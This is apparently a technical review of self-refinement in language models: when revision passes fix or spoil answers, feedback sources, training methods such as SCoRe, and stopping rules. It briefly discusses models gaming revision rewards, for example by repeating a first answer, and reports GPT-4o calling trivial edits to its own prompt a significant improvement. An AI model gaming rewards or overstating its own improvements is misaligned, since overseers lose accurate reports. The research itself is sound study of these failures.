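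Other results fit constant rates less well. GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy on Huang and colleagues' 200 math problems fell from 91.5% to 88.0%, then rose to 90.0%. Matching those figures exactly would require a correction rate of 1.40, which is impossible because a rate can't exceed 1. But the recovery was only four questions, so chance could explain it. Rahmani and colleagues saw a longer trend in open-ended answers, where models spoiled right answers at an increasing rate as the rounds went on.

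Li (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, gave DeepSeek-Chat three rounds to fix the 30 mistakes it had made on 500 math problems. It fixed six in the first round and no more in the next two. If it had kept fixing 20% of the remaining mistakes each round, it would have fixed about 15. GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku, which had made far more mistakes, kept improving through all three rounds.

Classifying answers only as right or wrong may also be too coarse. A wrong answer with one arithmetic slip is probably easier to fix than one that misread the question, but the formula treats them alike. Reitich checked how much this matters in a chain of two different steps, where Mistral reworked its answers using Llama 3.2's solutions and Qwen 2.5 then checked and corrected them. Multiplying the probabilities measured separately for each step roughly predicted the probabilities for the whole chain,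 though in one group of tasks one of the predictions was off by 0.13.

### How much corruption a pass can afford

Liu and Meng treat repeated revision as a control problem and advise running another pass only if ECR/EIR > Acc/(1 − Acc). This is the break-even condition with both sides divided by γ. They tested seven models on GSM8K, MATH (a set of harder math problems) and StrategyQA (yes-or-no questions that take several steps to answer).

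Only three models avoided losing accuracy: OpenAI's o3-mini gained 3.4 percentage points, Claude Opus 4.6 gained 0.6 and o4-mini stayed level. All three had corruption rates below 0.5%. GPT-5 was among the models that lost accuracy. When a prompt told GPT-4o-mini to verify its answer first, its corruption rate fell from 2% to 0%, and a loss of 6.2 points became a gain of 0.2. A single pass that makes 2% of right answers wrong can't lower accuracy by more than two points, so most of the original loss must have built up over repeated passes.

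The 0.5% boundary is unlikely to be a general rule. The largest corruption rate a pass can have without lowering accuracy is c(1 − p₀)/p₀, where c is the correction rate and p₀ is the initial accuracy. If c is 0.10, this limit is 0.53% at an initial accuracy of 0.95 but 6.7% at 0.60. A boundary near 0.5% therefore makes sense for strong models on tests where they already answer almost every question correctly. Some of the 29 models that Zhang tested gained accuracy despite corruption rates of 4.2% and 19.1%.

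The correction rate c is also hard to measure precisely when a model makes few mistakes. In Li's separate single-pass test, DeepSeek-Chat fixed five of its 30 mistakes, a correction rate of 16.7% with a 95% confidence interval of 6% to 35%. At the model's accuracy of 94%, the corruption rate above which a second pass would lower accuracy is between 0.4% and 2.2%. Li gave the models only their wrong answers to revise, so the study didn't measure corruption rates and can't show whether revising all the answers would raise accuracy.

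Li also reports that GPT-3.5, which was 66% accurate, fixed 26.8% of its mistakes. He suggests that stronger models correct a smaller share because their remaining mistakes are harder ones, such as misreading the problem. This is plausible, but the interval for GPT-3.5 (20% to 34%) lies inside DeepSeek's, so the difference could be due to chance.

### When some questions are easier than others

A single pair of rates can hide the fact that revision raises accuracy on some groups of questions and lowers it on others. Suppose a test has 100 easy questions, with p₀ = 0.9, c = 0.8 and γ = 0.02, and 100 hard ones, with p₀ = 0.5, c = 0.05 and γ = 0.3. The table shows the expected number of answers in each category.

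| | Easy | Hard | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right before the pass | 90 | 50 | 140 |
| Fixed | 8 | 2.5 | 10.5 |
| Spoiled | 1.8 | 15 | 16.8 |
| Right after the pass | 96.2 | 37.5 | 133.7 |

Revising every answer lowers accuracy from 0.700 to 0.669. Revising only the answers to easy questions raises it to 0.731, because 96.2 easy answers and 50 others are then right, out of 200. Accuracy on the easy questions rises here even though it starts high, because the model fixes most of its few mistakes and rarely makes a right answer wrong.

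The pooled correction rate is c = 10.5/60 = 0.175, and the pooled corruption rate is γ = 16.8/140 = 0.12. These rates are enough to show that revising every answer would lower accuracy, but not that revising half the questions would raise it. They also change on the next pass, even though the rates within each group stay the same. The first pass fixes most of the easy mistakes, so most of the remaining wrong answers are hard to fix. On the second pass, the pooled correction rate drops to 0.093 and the pooled corruption rate to 0.099. The first-pass pooled rates give a long-run accuracy of 0.593, but the average across the two groups approaches 0.559.

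A change in the mix of questions can cause a larger error. If the next test has 150 easy questions and 50 hard ones, its starting accuracy is 0.80. Predicting from the old pooled rates would give an accuracy of 0.739 after a second pass, but accuracy would rise to 0.815, so someone relying on those rates would turn off a pass that helps.

Reitich found errors of this kind in arithmetic problems at five levels of nesting, which Mistral reworked using Llama 3.2's solutions. He estimated the rates on two sets of problems and used them to predict accuracy on a third. When the mix of levels stayed the same, predictions from pooled rates were off by an average of 0.8 percentage points, about the same as predictions from separate rates for each level. On a single level, the average error rose to 7.1 points with pooled rates and 3.8 with separate ones. In the original mix, the errors from pooled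 rates at different levels had largely cancelled out.

*Rapid Fixes, Gradual Failures* had GPT-4, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 repeatedly repair their own code, and here too, whether a failed program was fixed depended overwhelmingly on the task.

Real questions aren't labelled as easy or hard, so Reitich looked for features of GSM8K problems that could stand in for those labels. Llama 3.2 wrote two answers to each problem and Qwen 2.5 chose one. Of six simple features, including the length of the problem and how many numbers it contained, the number of sentences best separated the problems where choosing raised accuracy from those where it lowered it. Accuracy rose on problems with up to five sentences but fell from 53.7% to 51.5% on longer ones. That drop is only three answers out of 134, and Reitich picked sentence count after comparing all six features on the same problems, so a rule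 based on it would need testing on new ones.

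## Choosing the refinement prompt and the source of feedback

The content of a refinement prompt strongly affects how many answers the model fixes and how many it spoils. With a prompt like "Improve this", the model has to find the faults and decide what counts as better. A prompt can instead include a goal, a list of requirements or a description of a particular fault, such as a failed test. Models usually do much better when the prompt specifies what to fix, although weaker models often fail even then.

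### Self-Refine

In *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023), a single model writes an answer, criticizes it and revises it, with no extra training. Much later research builds on this procedure.

1. **Generate.** The model receives the task and writes a first answer.
2. **Criticize.** The same model receives the task and the latest answer, and writes feedback.
3. **Revise.** The model receives the task, every earlier answer and all the feedback, and writes a new answer.
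4. **Repeat.** Steps 2 and 3 continue until the feedback signals that the answer is good enough or the loop reaches its limit, which was four rounds in the experiments.

If x is the task, yₜ the answer after t revisions and M the model, the two repeated steps are

fbₜ = M(x, yₜ)

yₜ₊₁ = M(x, y₀, fb₀, …, yₜ, fbₜ)

with a different instruction for each step. The task appears in every input, so the model can always check its answer against the original question.

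In one of the paper's examples, the task is to write a program that adds the whole numbers from 1 to N. The programs below and the comment about the formula come from that example. The prompts and the final check are illustrative.

| Step | Prompt | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Generate | "Write a Python function that returns the sum of the whole numbers from 1 to N." | A loop that adds the numbers one at a time |
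| Criticize | "Below are a task and a program. List anything that makes the program wrong or slow. For each fault, quote the line and say what to change. If there are no faults, reply only NO FAULTS." | "The loop is slow. Use the formula N(N + 1)/2." |
| Revise | "Below are a task, the earlier programs and the comments on them. Fix the faults in the latest comments and change nothing else. Return the whole program." | A one-line function that uses the formula |
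| Criticize again | The same criticism prompt, with the new program | "NO FAULTS", which ends the loop |

Even this revision changes some outputs as well as the speed. Given −3, the loop returns 0 and the formula returns 3. The difference is harmless here because the task involves only numbers from 1 upward, but it could break other code that relied on getting 0.

Madaan and colleagues put worked examples in their prompts to encourage feedback that quoted the faulty part and proposed a concrete change. They tested the procedure on seven tasks. The results for GPT-4 are below.

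| Task | Single answer | With Self-Refine |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue replies | 25.4 | 74.6 |
| Reversing the sentiment of a review | 3.8 | 36.2 |
| Writing a sentence with 20 to 30 required words | 15.0 | 45.0 |
| Making code readable | 27.4 | 56.2 |
| Inventing acronyms | 30.4 | 56.0 |
| Making code faster | 27.3 | 36.0 |
| Math problems | 92.9 | 93.1 |

The average gain across tasks and models was about 20 points, but this figure mixes different kinds of score. The two dialogue scores are the percentages of comparisons in which judges preferred each version, so they add up to 100. A gap of 49.2 points therefore means that judges preferred the refined reply in about three comparisons out of four, but it does not measure how many replies were good. The gains for code speed and math are easier to interpret and much smaller.

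Math hardly improved because the models rarely found their mistakes. ChatGPT's feedback was "everything looks good" for 94% of the problems. When an outside source indicated whether the current answer was wrong, the gain rose to more than five points. (GPT-4 even lost accuracy when it reviewed its math answers unaided, as "Working out whether a second pass raises or lowers accuracy" describes.)

Specific feedback also did better than generic feedback. On reversing sentiment, ChatGPT scored 43.2 with specific feedback, 31.2 with generic feedback and 0 with none. The differences were much smaller on making code faster, where it scored 27.5, 26.0 and 24.8, in the same order.

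Madaan and colleagues examined 35 failures by hand. In 61%, the feedback contained an unsuitable fix, and in another 33% it gave the wrong location for the error. The model incorrectly applied good feedback in only 6%. The sample is small and the models are old, but the pattern suggests a better source of feedback would have helped more than a better revision prompt.

### Vague and targeted instructions

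Javaji, Gauri and Zhu (2025), in *Another Turn, Better Output?*, compared vague requests with targeted ones over 12 turns, counting the initial answer as the first. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-OSS-20B and Llama 3.1 8B on 50 tasks in scientific ideas, 50 in code and 50 in difficult math. The vague prompts asked the model to "improve" the work, "make it better" or "refine" it. The targeted ones asked for more novel or more practical ideas, faster or more readable code, and more detailed steps or a different method in math.

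For ideas, the targeted prompts quickly improved one quality but made others worse. In one chain, Claude first proposed a swarm of small sensors to map ocean currents. Asked repeatedly for something more novel and surprising, it was proposing quantum-entangled organisms by turn 3. By then, the AI judge's score for originality had risen from 6 to 9 out of 10, and its score for feasibility had fallen from 5 to 1. By turn 12, Claude was describing the ocean as the universe's unfinished autobiography. Asking for practical ideas had the opposite effect, and Claude's ideas had nearly perfect feasibility scores by turn 8.

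Revision harmed code most. Claude and GPT-OSS-20B had their highest pass rates on turn 1, before any revision, although Javaji and colleagues write that gains in code come early. Claude's pass rate began at 90% under the prompt for speed. Both models' rates then fell steeply, often to near zero by turn 4.

Claude's and GPT-OSS-20B's programs also grew to roughly 22 to 44 times their original length under the vague prompts, and roughly 8 to 14 times under the targeted ones. A narrower goal therefore limited the growth, but the programs still deteriorated. Repeated requests for speed cut Claude's score for pragmatism, meaning how well the size of a solution suits the problem, from 9.34 to 2.44.

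Part of the collapse may have happened because later prompts left out the task. The protocol was memoryless, and only the first prompt included the surrounding code that each program had to fit. In one chain, Llama's program passed its tests for four turns and then failed because the function plot_solution no longer existed. A model with the task in its prompt would have been more likely to keep the name. But Woolf's second revision also crashed, even though the model had the whole conversation in its context, so the missing task is unlikely to be the only cause. A control group that received the task on every turn would have shown how much the omission mattered.

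In math, by contrast, most of the new correct answers appeared in turns 8 to 12. Averaged over all the prompts, Claude's accuracy rose from 32.4% to 45.2% and Llama's from 6.9% to 40.5%. Nearly all the best results came from asking the model to elaborate on each step, which brought Claude to 76%, GPT-OSS-20B to 74% and Llama to 82% by the final turn. Asking for a different method often left accuracy below 20%.

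A written solution usually contains much of the information in the problem, which may be why removing the original prompt hurt math less than code. Writing out each step could also expose errors that a shorter solution hid. Still, it is surprising that a small model's score rose from about 7% to 82% on problems this hard and ended above Claude's. A Gemini model graded all 12 attempts together, with access to the correct answer, and it may have been lenient toward long solutions. The experiment is worth repeating with stricter grading before anyone builds a system around the result.

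The vague prompt was less reliable even when it helped. In one chain, Claude first answered that a number n had to be at least 15, when the correct minimum was 14. It gave the correct answer on turns 3 to 6, then went back to 15 on turn 7 and kept that answer.

The exact wording of the vague prompt given to the models is also uncertain. The main text quotes it as "This code can be better. Improve it", while the appendix has "This code is good, improve it". Only the first wording implies that the code has a fault, and such differences can affect how readily a model changes a correct answer.

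### Telling the model what to fix

*RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) measures how much models improve when told what is wrong with their answers. The benchmark has 1,000 problems from 11 fields, including law, math and the humanities. Each problem comes with a checklist of about ten yes-or-no questions, and GPT-4.1 judges whether a response meets each item. A response passes only if it meets all of them.

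The researchers gave 34 models up to five turns. In one condition, the models had to find the faults themselves and could stop when they chose. In the other, each request listed the checklist items that the previous response had missed. The table gives the percentage of responses that passed.

| Model | First answer | Turn 5, unaided | Turn 5, told what to fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.5 | 31.3 | 94.7 |
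| GPT-5 | 27.5 | 29.1 | 79.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 18.7 | 20.8 | 98.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 8.1 | 7.9 | 91.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 4.7 | 4.6 | 69.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.4 | 1.0 | 30.1 |

The best unaided result was Gemini 2.5 Pro's 31.3%. This is better than it sounds because the pass mark is so strict. A response with an independent 89% chance of meeting each of ten items would meet all ten only 31% of the time. The small gain over five turns is more informative than the low score.

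The guided results probably overstate what ordinary feedback can do. Lee and colleagues derived most of the checklists from reference answers, so an item can reveal part of the answer. They also used the same checklist both to give feedback and to mark the answers. Ordinary feedback, such as a manager's comment that a report "needs more depth", gives far less information.

In a further test, Lee and colleagues gave two models the full checklist without saying which items they had missed. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score on turn 5 rose from 31.3% to 75.8%, and Llama 3.1 70B's rose from 4.6% to 48.2%. The models could evidently meet many requirements once they knew what they were. This is also the easiest lesson to apply, since anyone who knows the requirements can put them in the prompt.

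Feedback on some faults does little to fix the others. When the researchers disclosed only half of each checklist, the models handled those items well but continued to struggle with the rest.

### Where the feedback comes from

A person who has tried to use an answer can notice faults that the model misses. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) planted errors in good responses to hard questions. For example, they removed the condition from a database command meant to delete inactive accounts, so that it would delete every account. They then had two models revise the responses with and without simulated user feedback, and repeated the comparison with real feedback from recorded conversations.

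| Model and data | Fixed without feedback | Fixed with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, planted errors | 86.3% | 95.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, planted errors | 42.7% | 77.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, real conversations | 70% | 89% |
| Qwen3-8B, real conversations | 26% | 53% |

Gemini 3 Flash found most of the planted errors unaided, so a general request to improve can help a newer model considerably. But a model may find it harder to spot a mistake that comes from its own misunderstanding than one inserted into the text.

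A second model giving feedback in place of a person can miss the same faults as the first. Don-Yehiya and colleagues took cases where Gemini 3 Flash fixed a problem when given feedback but not without it, and asked Gemini 3.1 Pro which of the two revisions was better. It chose the one with the fix in 54.6% of cases with planted problems and 34% of cases from real conversations, counting ties as failures. The 34% figure is less certain because, on real conversations, the automatic check for whether a revision had fixed the problem agreed only weakly with human annotators.

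The amount of detail in the feedback matters too. In *Feedback Friction*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) let models retry their wrong answers for up to ten rounds. In one condition, the models were told only that their answer was wrong. In another, GPT-4.1 mini used the correct answer, and a worked solution where one existed, to explain the mistake without revealing the answer. With these explanations, Llama 4 Maverick eventually solved 73.3% of problems from AIME, a high-school math competition, compared with about 47% when told only that it was wrong.

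Even with explanations, every model fell short of the accuracy it could have reached by using all the feedback. The best models were 15 to 25 points short on AIME. On multiple-choice questions, some models kept choosing the same one or two options after learning that these were wrong. A model that never repeated a rejected option would need at most three corrections on a four-option question. The set-up also favored the models, because oracle stopping ended refinement once an answer was correct, so they could not change a correct answer to a wrong one.

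Small models have trouble writing useful feedback even when they are given the correct answer. In *More Yap Less Meaning*, Igitkhanian and Arakelyan (2026) gave eight models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters their own wrong reasoning and the correct answer. Each model wrote itself a hint that left out the answer, then used the hint to try again. Accuracy rose by only 4.4 percentage points on average. Combinations of model and dataset with longer hints tended to gain less, and the long hints often contained repetition or irrelevant statements. Asking a small model for a more thorough critique may therefore backfire.

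### When exact feedback is not enough

Results after feedback can be poor because the feedback is wrong or incomplete, or because the model is unable to act on it. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, removed the first cause by using requirements that a simple program can check. The program reported every remaining violation after each draft, and they used the same rules to judge whether the final text succeeded.

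The three kinds of task had 480 cases each. Exact-length tasks required an exact number of words and certain phrases. Lexical tasks required particular words, sometimes in fixed positions. Compositional tasks required a set number of sentences and also forbade certain words or limited sentence length. Nineteen models could each make up to eight revisions, with the earlier drafts and feedback in view. For five of the models, the table shows the percentage of cases in which each met every requirement.

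| Model | Exact length | Lexical | Compositional | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 99.6 | 99.8 | 100.0 | 99.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 99.0 | 98.8 | 99.2 | 99.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.4 | 50.8 | 97.3 | 75.8 |
| Qwen3 32B | 30.0 | 40.2 | 97.9 | 56.0 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 1.5 | 24.2 | 26.5 | 17.4 |

When Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 14B started from the same Qwen drafts on exact-length tasks, Llama succeeded in 84.6% of cases and Qwen in 15.8%, so better first drafts don't explain the differences between models. Size is also a poor predictor of success, since Llama 3.1 8B did far better than the much larger Qwen3 32B.

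Length makes the problem easy to see. Let dₜ be the number of words by which a draft exceeds its target, and suppose that the model always makes a fraction g of the requested change. Then

dₜ₊₁ = (1 − g)dₜ

A 116-word draft with a target of 100 would develop as follows.

| g | Successive word counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 116, 100 | Correct after one pass |
| 0.5 | 116, 108, 104, 102, 101 | Slow approach to the target |
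| 0 | 116, 116, 116 | Fixed point at the wrong length |
| 2 | 116, 84, 116, 84 | Cycle |

The feedback is equally accurate in all four rows. Real models are less regular than this. Qwen3 32B tended to delete too many words when its text was too long and to add too few when it was too short. For another Qwen model, Qwen3 30B-A3B, the median change in word count was zero for every request the researchers tried between deleting 10 words and adding 20. A model must also keep everything that is already correct, because cutting 16 words to fix the length can remove a required phrase and create a new violation.

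Depending on the kind of task, 79% to 90% of failed runs repeated an earlier draft character for character, and 49% to 71% ended with three identical drafts, even though the models had a correct list of the remaining faults each time.

Clearing the history helped models stop repeating drafts, but seldom helped them complete the task. Jiang, Liu and colleagues took runs of an exact-length task in which the model had begun to repeat itself and removed the earlier drafts and feedback, keeping the task, the current draft and its violations. The rate at which Llama 3.1 8B produced a new draft on the next pass rose by 42 percentage points, but its final success rate rose by only 11 points, to 21.7%. For GLM-4 9B, the increases were 49 and 5 points. With other models and tasks, removing the history sometimes made repetition more likely.

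Knowing what is wrong with a draft and being able to change only that are therefore separate abilities. In RefineBench, strong models mainly didn't know what was wrong, and did well once they were told. In the exact-feedback test, weaker models were told exactly what was wrong and still couldn't make the edit. Anyone planning to build an elaborate critic can find out which problem they have by writing exact corrections for a few dozen drafts by hand. If the model can't carry those out, a better critic won't help. The strongest current models can usually make exact corrections to length and wording, but this may not extend to harder edits, such as restructuring an argument or a large program.

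### Training a model to correct itself

Developers can also change how a model revises by training it. One method is to collect wrong answers with their corrections and train the model to imitate the corrections. *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found that this method taught a model to repair a fixed set of faulty programs but made it worse at revising its own programs, whose mistakes can differ from those in the examples.

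The paper's alternative, SCoRe, uses reinforcement learning. The model answers each question twice, an automatic check scores both answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. If only correct answers are rewarded, the model can do well by giving its best answer first and then repeating it. SCoRe therefore first trains the second attempt while keeping the first close to the original model's. It then adds a bonus for turning a wrong answer into a right one and a penalty for the reverse, as *A Rolling Stone Gathers No Moss* (2025) explains in its reimplementation.

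On MATH, SCoRe raised the share of wrong answers fixed on the second attempt from 9.5% to 14.5%. Changes from right to wrong fell from 15.8% to 1.4%, so most of the benefit came from leaving right answers alone. With SCoRe, accuracy rose by 4.4 points between the first and second attempts.

Later methods keep the reinforcement learning and vary the reward. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) reviews several of them and concludes that reinforcement learning, rather than imitation of examples, makes self-correction usable. *MM-ReCoder* (2026), which trains models to write code that reproduces a chart, adds a bonus when the second attempt scores higher than the first. On its own, this bonus would encourage weaker first attempts, so the reward can also include the first attempt's score. First attempts also improved during training.

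Abbasloo and Cheng (2026), in *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back*, train a model to deal with objections. The model answers a question, argues against its own answer in a separate context, and then judges whether the objection's answer is correct before giving a final one. The model doesn't see the correct answer when it writes the objection, so it argues against right and wrong answers alike and can't learn that an objection always means an error.

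The model earns 1 for a correct first answer, 1 for a correct final answer and 0.4 for judging the objection correctly. That final answer earns 2 instead of 1 if both the first answer and the objection were wrong. The model loses 0.5 if it abandons a right answer or ends up wrong after rejecting a correct objection. Excluding penalties for bad formatting, the totals are as follows.

| First answer | Objection | What the model does | Reward |
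|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Rejects the objection and keeps its answer | 1 + 1 + 0.4 = 2.4 |
| Right | Wrong | Accepts the objection | 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 |
| Wrong | Right | Accepts the objection | 1 + 0.4 = 1.4 |
| Wrong | Right | Rejects the objection and keeps its answer | −0.5 |

The right decision is worth 1.9 more than the wrong one whether it means keeping an answer or changing it, so a model can't gain from a general tendency to do either.

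Before this training, Qwen3-8B kept its right answer against a wrong objection only 53.3% of the time, and Gemma-2 9B only 25.1%. They accepted correct objections 84.1% and 93.2% of the time, respectively, so they were mostly giving in to any objection. Abbasloo and Cheng then tested the trained models against objections from 11 leading models not used in the training. On average, the share of right answers they gave up was 25 percentage points lower for Qwen and 36 points lower for Gemma than after ordinary training for accuracy.

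Their own version of SCoRe gave up right answers about as often as the untrained model did. This doesn't contradict the gains on MATH, because SCoRe trains a model to recheck its answer, while this test gave it a persuasive wrong argument. The result also doesn't show how the new method would affect a model's response to a plain request to improve.

### What reasoning models leave for another pass

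Reasoning models already do much of this work inside a single response, drafting a solution, checking it and trying alternatives before giving an answer. On a problem about throwing balls into boxes, for example, DeepSeek-R1 identified a difficulty with its first approach, wrote "Wait" and considered two other ways to model the problem. Lee and colleagues found many such checks in its first responses.

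The checks became much rarer once the model had an answer to review. DeepSeek-R1's reasoning shrank by 69.7% after the first turn. In the third turn on the same problem, the model mostly confirmed that the existing solution was consistent and concluded that the solution needed no real changes.

Lee and colleagues also tracked how DeepSeek-R1's results changed from turn to turn. On the first revision, 1.4% of all results went from wrong to right and 2.6% from right to wrong, which means that 2.6% of the wrong results were corrected and 5.7% of the right ones were corrupted. On the second revision, those last two rates rose to 14.5% and 43.3%. Some of the increase could be an artifact, because a model that replies "no changes needed" without repeating its answer may fail checks that it passed before.

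Other reasoning models usually did only slightly better. Over five unaided turns, the reasoning version of Qwen3-30B-A3B gained 1.4 points, while the version without reasoning lost 1.6. Letting Gemini 2.5 Pro reason for longer raised its scores but didn't make the later turns much more useful. Gains were larger in law, at 7.8 points for Claude Opus 4.1 and 5.0 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Newer models may gain more from reviewing their answers, or less if their first responses already contain better checks.

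So telling a reasoning model to "check your answer" mostly makes it repeat work it has just done. Another pass is more useful if the input contains something new, such as an error message, a missed requirement or a reader's complaint. A new goal can also justify another pass, such as turning a correct report into a one-page summary.

### Matching the request to the task

The table matches common tasks with the instruction and feedback that the evidence favors. In every case, the prompt should include the original task. The section "Deciding when to revise, when to stop and which version to keep" covers how many passes to run.

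| Task | Instruction | Feedback | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code that has to work | Fix the reported failure and leave the rest alone | Test results and error messages | An inference from Javaji and colleagues, whose models saw neither test results nor the task while revising, and whose programs soon failed |
| Code that should be faster or clearer | Name one goal and require the same behavior | A comment on the slow or unclear part, plus tests | Specific feedback did slightly better in Madaan and colleagues' test, and targeted prompts limited code growth |
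| Math | Write out each step in more detail | An outside check, with an explanation of the error | Strong for explained feedback (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues), less certain for "elaborate" |
| New ideas | Ask for novelty briefly, then for practicality | A person's view of what is feasible | Each prompt worked separately, but Javaji and colleagues didn't test the sequence |
| Essays, legal analysis and reports | List the requirements | The requirements that the draft misses | Large gains in Lee and colleagues' test, with feedback more exact than most users could give |
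| Text with strict limits on length or wording | State the size and place of each correction | A program that checks every limit | Near-perfect results for the best models and frequent failure for weaker ones (Jiang, Liu and colleagues) |
| Finished prose that needs polish | Change a sentence only if the change clearly improves it | A list of the facts and hedges to preserve | Wu and colleagues' abstracts settled quickly under such a prompt |
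| A disputed answer | Judge the objection before answering again | The objection and the reasons for it | Asking for a verdict first helped some versions of Qwen3-8B and did no harm to the others (Abbasloo and Cheng) |

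## Deciding when to revise, when to stop and which version to keep

Anyone using revision passes has to decide whether to revise at all, when to stop, and which version to keep. Many scripts instead revise every answer a set number of times and return the last version, which wastes passes on some answers and makes others worse.

### Whether to revise at all

Revision raises accuracy only if it fixes more answers than it spoils (the break-even condition in "Working out whether a second pass raises or lowers accuracy"). Zhang compared answers before and after one revision for 29 open-weight models on three tests: BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage), GSM8K, and Corr2Cause (whether a set of correlations supports a causal claim). Revision lowered accuracy for 20 of the 28 models compared on BoolQ, 10 of 28 on GSM8K and 9 of 26 on Corr2Cause.

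The largest gain was on GSM8K, where Llama-3.1-8B fixed 381 wrong answers and made 44 right ones wrong, raising its accuracy from 17.4% to 43.0%. The largest drop was on BoolQ, where Qwen2.5-7B fell from 80.8% to 72.3%.

Llama's gain may be partly due to a weak first attempt. In Zhang's runs, Qwen2.5-7B answered only 21.7% of GSM8K questions correctly at first. In *Sample More, Reflect Less* (Mirzaei, 2026), the same model scored 88.7% on 150 of those questions when it wrote out its reasoning. Zhang's first answers probably contained little reasoning, so a second pass could help simply by giving a model another chance to work through the problem. Some of the large losses are also hard to interpret. Devstral 2 fell from 91.4% to 30.5% on BoolQ, but Zhang marked answers wrong if the software couldn't read them, so part of that fall may be due to formatting.

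Spoiling a correct answer can also do more harm than fixing a wrong one does good, for instance if users have already acted on the first answer. Llama-3.1-8B fixed 8.7 answers for each one it spoiled on GSM8K, while Olmo-3.1-32B fixed 2.4 on BoolQ (96 fixed, 40 spoiled). If spoiling an answer is three times as bad as fixing one is good, revision is still worthwhile for Llama on GSM8K but not for Olmo on BoolQ.

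Zhang also compared five revision prompts on BoolQ, using 11 models and the same first answers for every prompt. The neutral prompt asked for a quick double-check and told the model not to change its answer unless the question contradicted it. Two pushed the model to keep its answer, one mildly and one firmly, and two pushed it to switch. All five lowered average accuracy, and the neutral one lowered it least. Stronger pressure to switch added more harmful changes than helpful ones. Zhang gives no margins of error for this comparison, and the ranking may differ on other tests.

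### Revising only some answers

A *gate* is a classifier that determines from the first answer whether to run the revision. Zhang's gates used signals such as the probabilities of the answer's tokens, its length and whether it had the expected format. Training a gate requires questions with known answers, but running it doesn't. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Model and test | First answer | Always revise | Gate |
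|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, BoolQ | 80.8 | 72.3 | 86.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 17.4 | 43.0 | 43.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, Corr2Cause | 66.6 | 77.8 | 71.3 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B, Corr2Cause | 56.1 | 83.7 | 56.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, Corr2Cause | 81.7 | 40.4 | 80.5 |

The gate turned a loss into a gain for Qwen2.5-7B. It made little difference for Llama-3.1-8B. Based on Zhang's counts, it appears to have blocked 20 of that model's 44 harmful changes but also 12 of its 381 fixes, a net benefit of eight answers out of 1,319. For Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B, the gate prevented a gain of almost 28 points.

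The gate did worse than always revising in 20 of the 78 combinations that have a gate result, though by more than one point in only three. Zhang also recorded a choice among the three policies for each of the 82 combinations, and in 10 of them the chosen policy still did worse than the first answers.

Zhang calls the gate results exploratory. The surviving records don't show that every gate was tested only on questions not used to train or tune it, so some of the reported gains may be too high. The study also didn't include the leading commercial models. The results are a good reason to compare always revising, never revising and using a gate on one's own questions, but they give weaker support for building a gate. If always revising or never revising works about as well as a gate, it is easier to maintain.

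### When to stop

Once revision has started, a script needs a rule for ending it. The common rules respond to different things.

| Rule | Stops when | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Edit size | The text has almost stopped changing | Ignores whether the text is right |
| Fixed limit | A set number of passes have run | Ignores the text altogether |
| Repeated answer | An earlier answer comes back | Detects a cycle but doesn't identify the best version in it |
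| Model's verdict | The model reports that it has finished | Varies greatly between models |
| Outside score | A test result reaches a threshold | Needs a test that measures the right thing |

Wu and colleagues propose the edit-size rule because edits to the abstracts they studied shrank roughly exponentially ("Where repeated revision leads"). The rule suits finished prose, where the aim is to avoid further passes that only move commas. It is a poor test of correctness, because a model that can't detect an error will leave it unchanged. Even when given an exact list of their faults, weak models often repeated the same failed draft ("Choosing the refinement prompt and the source of feedback").

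The rule can also miss the one edit that matters, such as a corrected figure. For questions with a short final answer, comparing only the final answers from each version is better.

A stopping rule that uses estimated error instead of edit size has the same problem. The system in *CyberCorrect* (Wu, Liu and Shu, 2026) gives each answer an error score from 0 to 1 and stops when the score changes by less than 0.05. An answer that scores 0.90 and then 0.88 therefore counts as converged, although the system still rates it as almost certainly faulty. A stopping rule should check the score itself as well as how much it changed.

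A fixed limit on revision passes is crude but useful as a backstop. With CyberCorrect, GPT-4's accuracy was 73.4% with a limit of one pass, 78.2% with two, 79.8% with three and 79.6% with four. Three isn't the best limit for every task, since some of the math gains in Javaji and colleagues' experiment appeared only after turn 8.

### Asking the model whether it has finished

*Cycle-of-Thought* (2026) answers questions about tables in document images. Like Self-Refine, it ends the loop based on the model's own feedback, but it also sets a confidence threshold. The critic must report that no further changes are needed and rate its confidence at 4 out of 5 or higher.

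Some models declare their work finished far more often than others. Stroganov (2026), in *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, let six models repeatedly rewrite their own system prompts, test the results and declare when they were done. Each model had nine runs, normally with a limit of 20 versions. Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 declared themselves finished in all nine, usually within a few versions. GPT-4o did so in one. Stroganov extended one of its other runs to 101 versions, and it still hadn't stopped.

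By then GPT-4o was mostly swapping adjectives. Between versions 49 and 50, it changed "Enhanced" to "Unbounded" and "Innovative" to "Pioneering", kept the same eight sections, and described the result as a significant improvement. About 30% of the distinct words were new in each version, so a rule that stops when edits get small wouldn't have ended the run either. The instruction also mattered. Across all six models, 15 of 18 runs ended with such a declaration when the model had no assigned goal, but only 7 of 18 when it had to create a "better version" of itself. System prompts have no correct answer, so these rates may not carry over to math or code.

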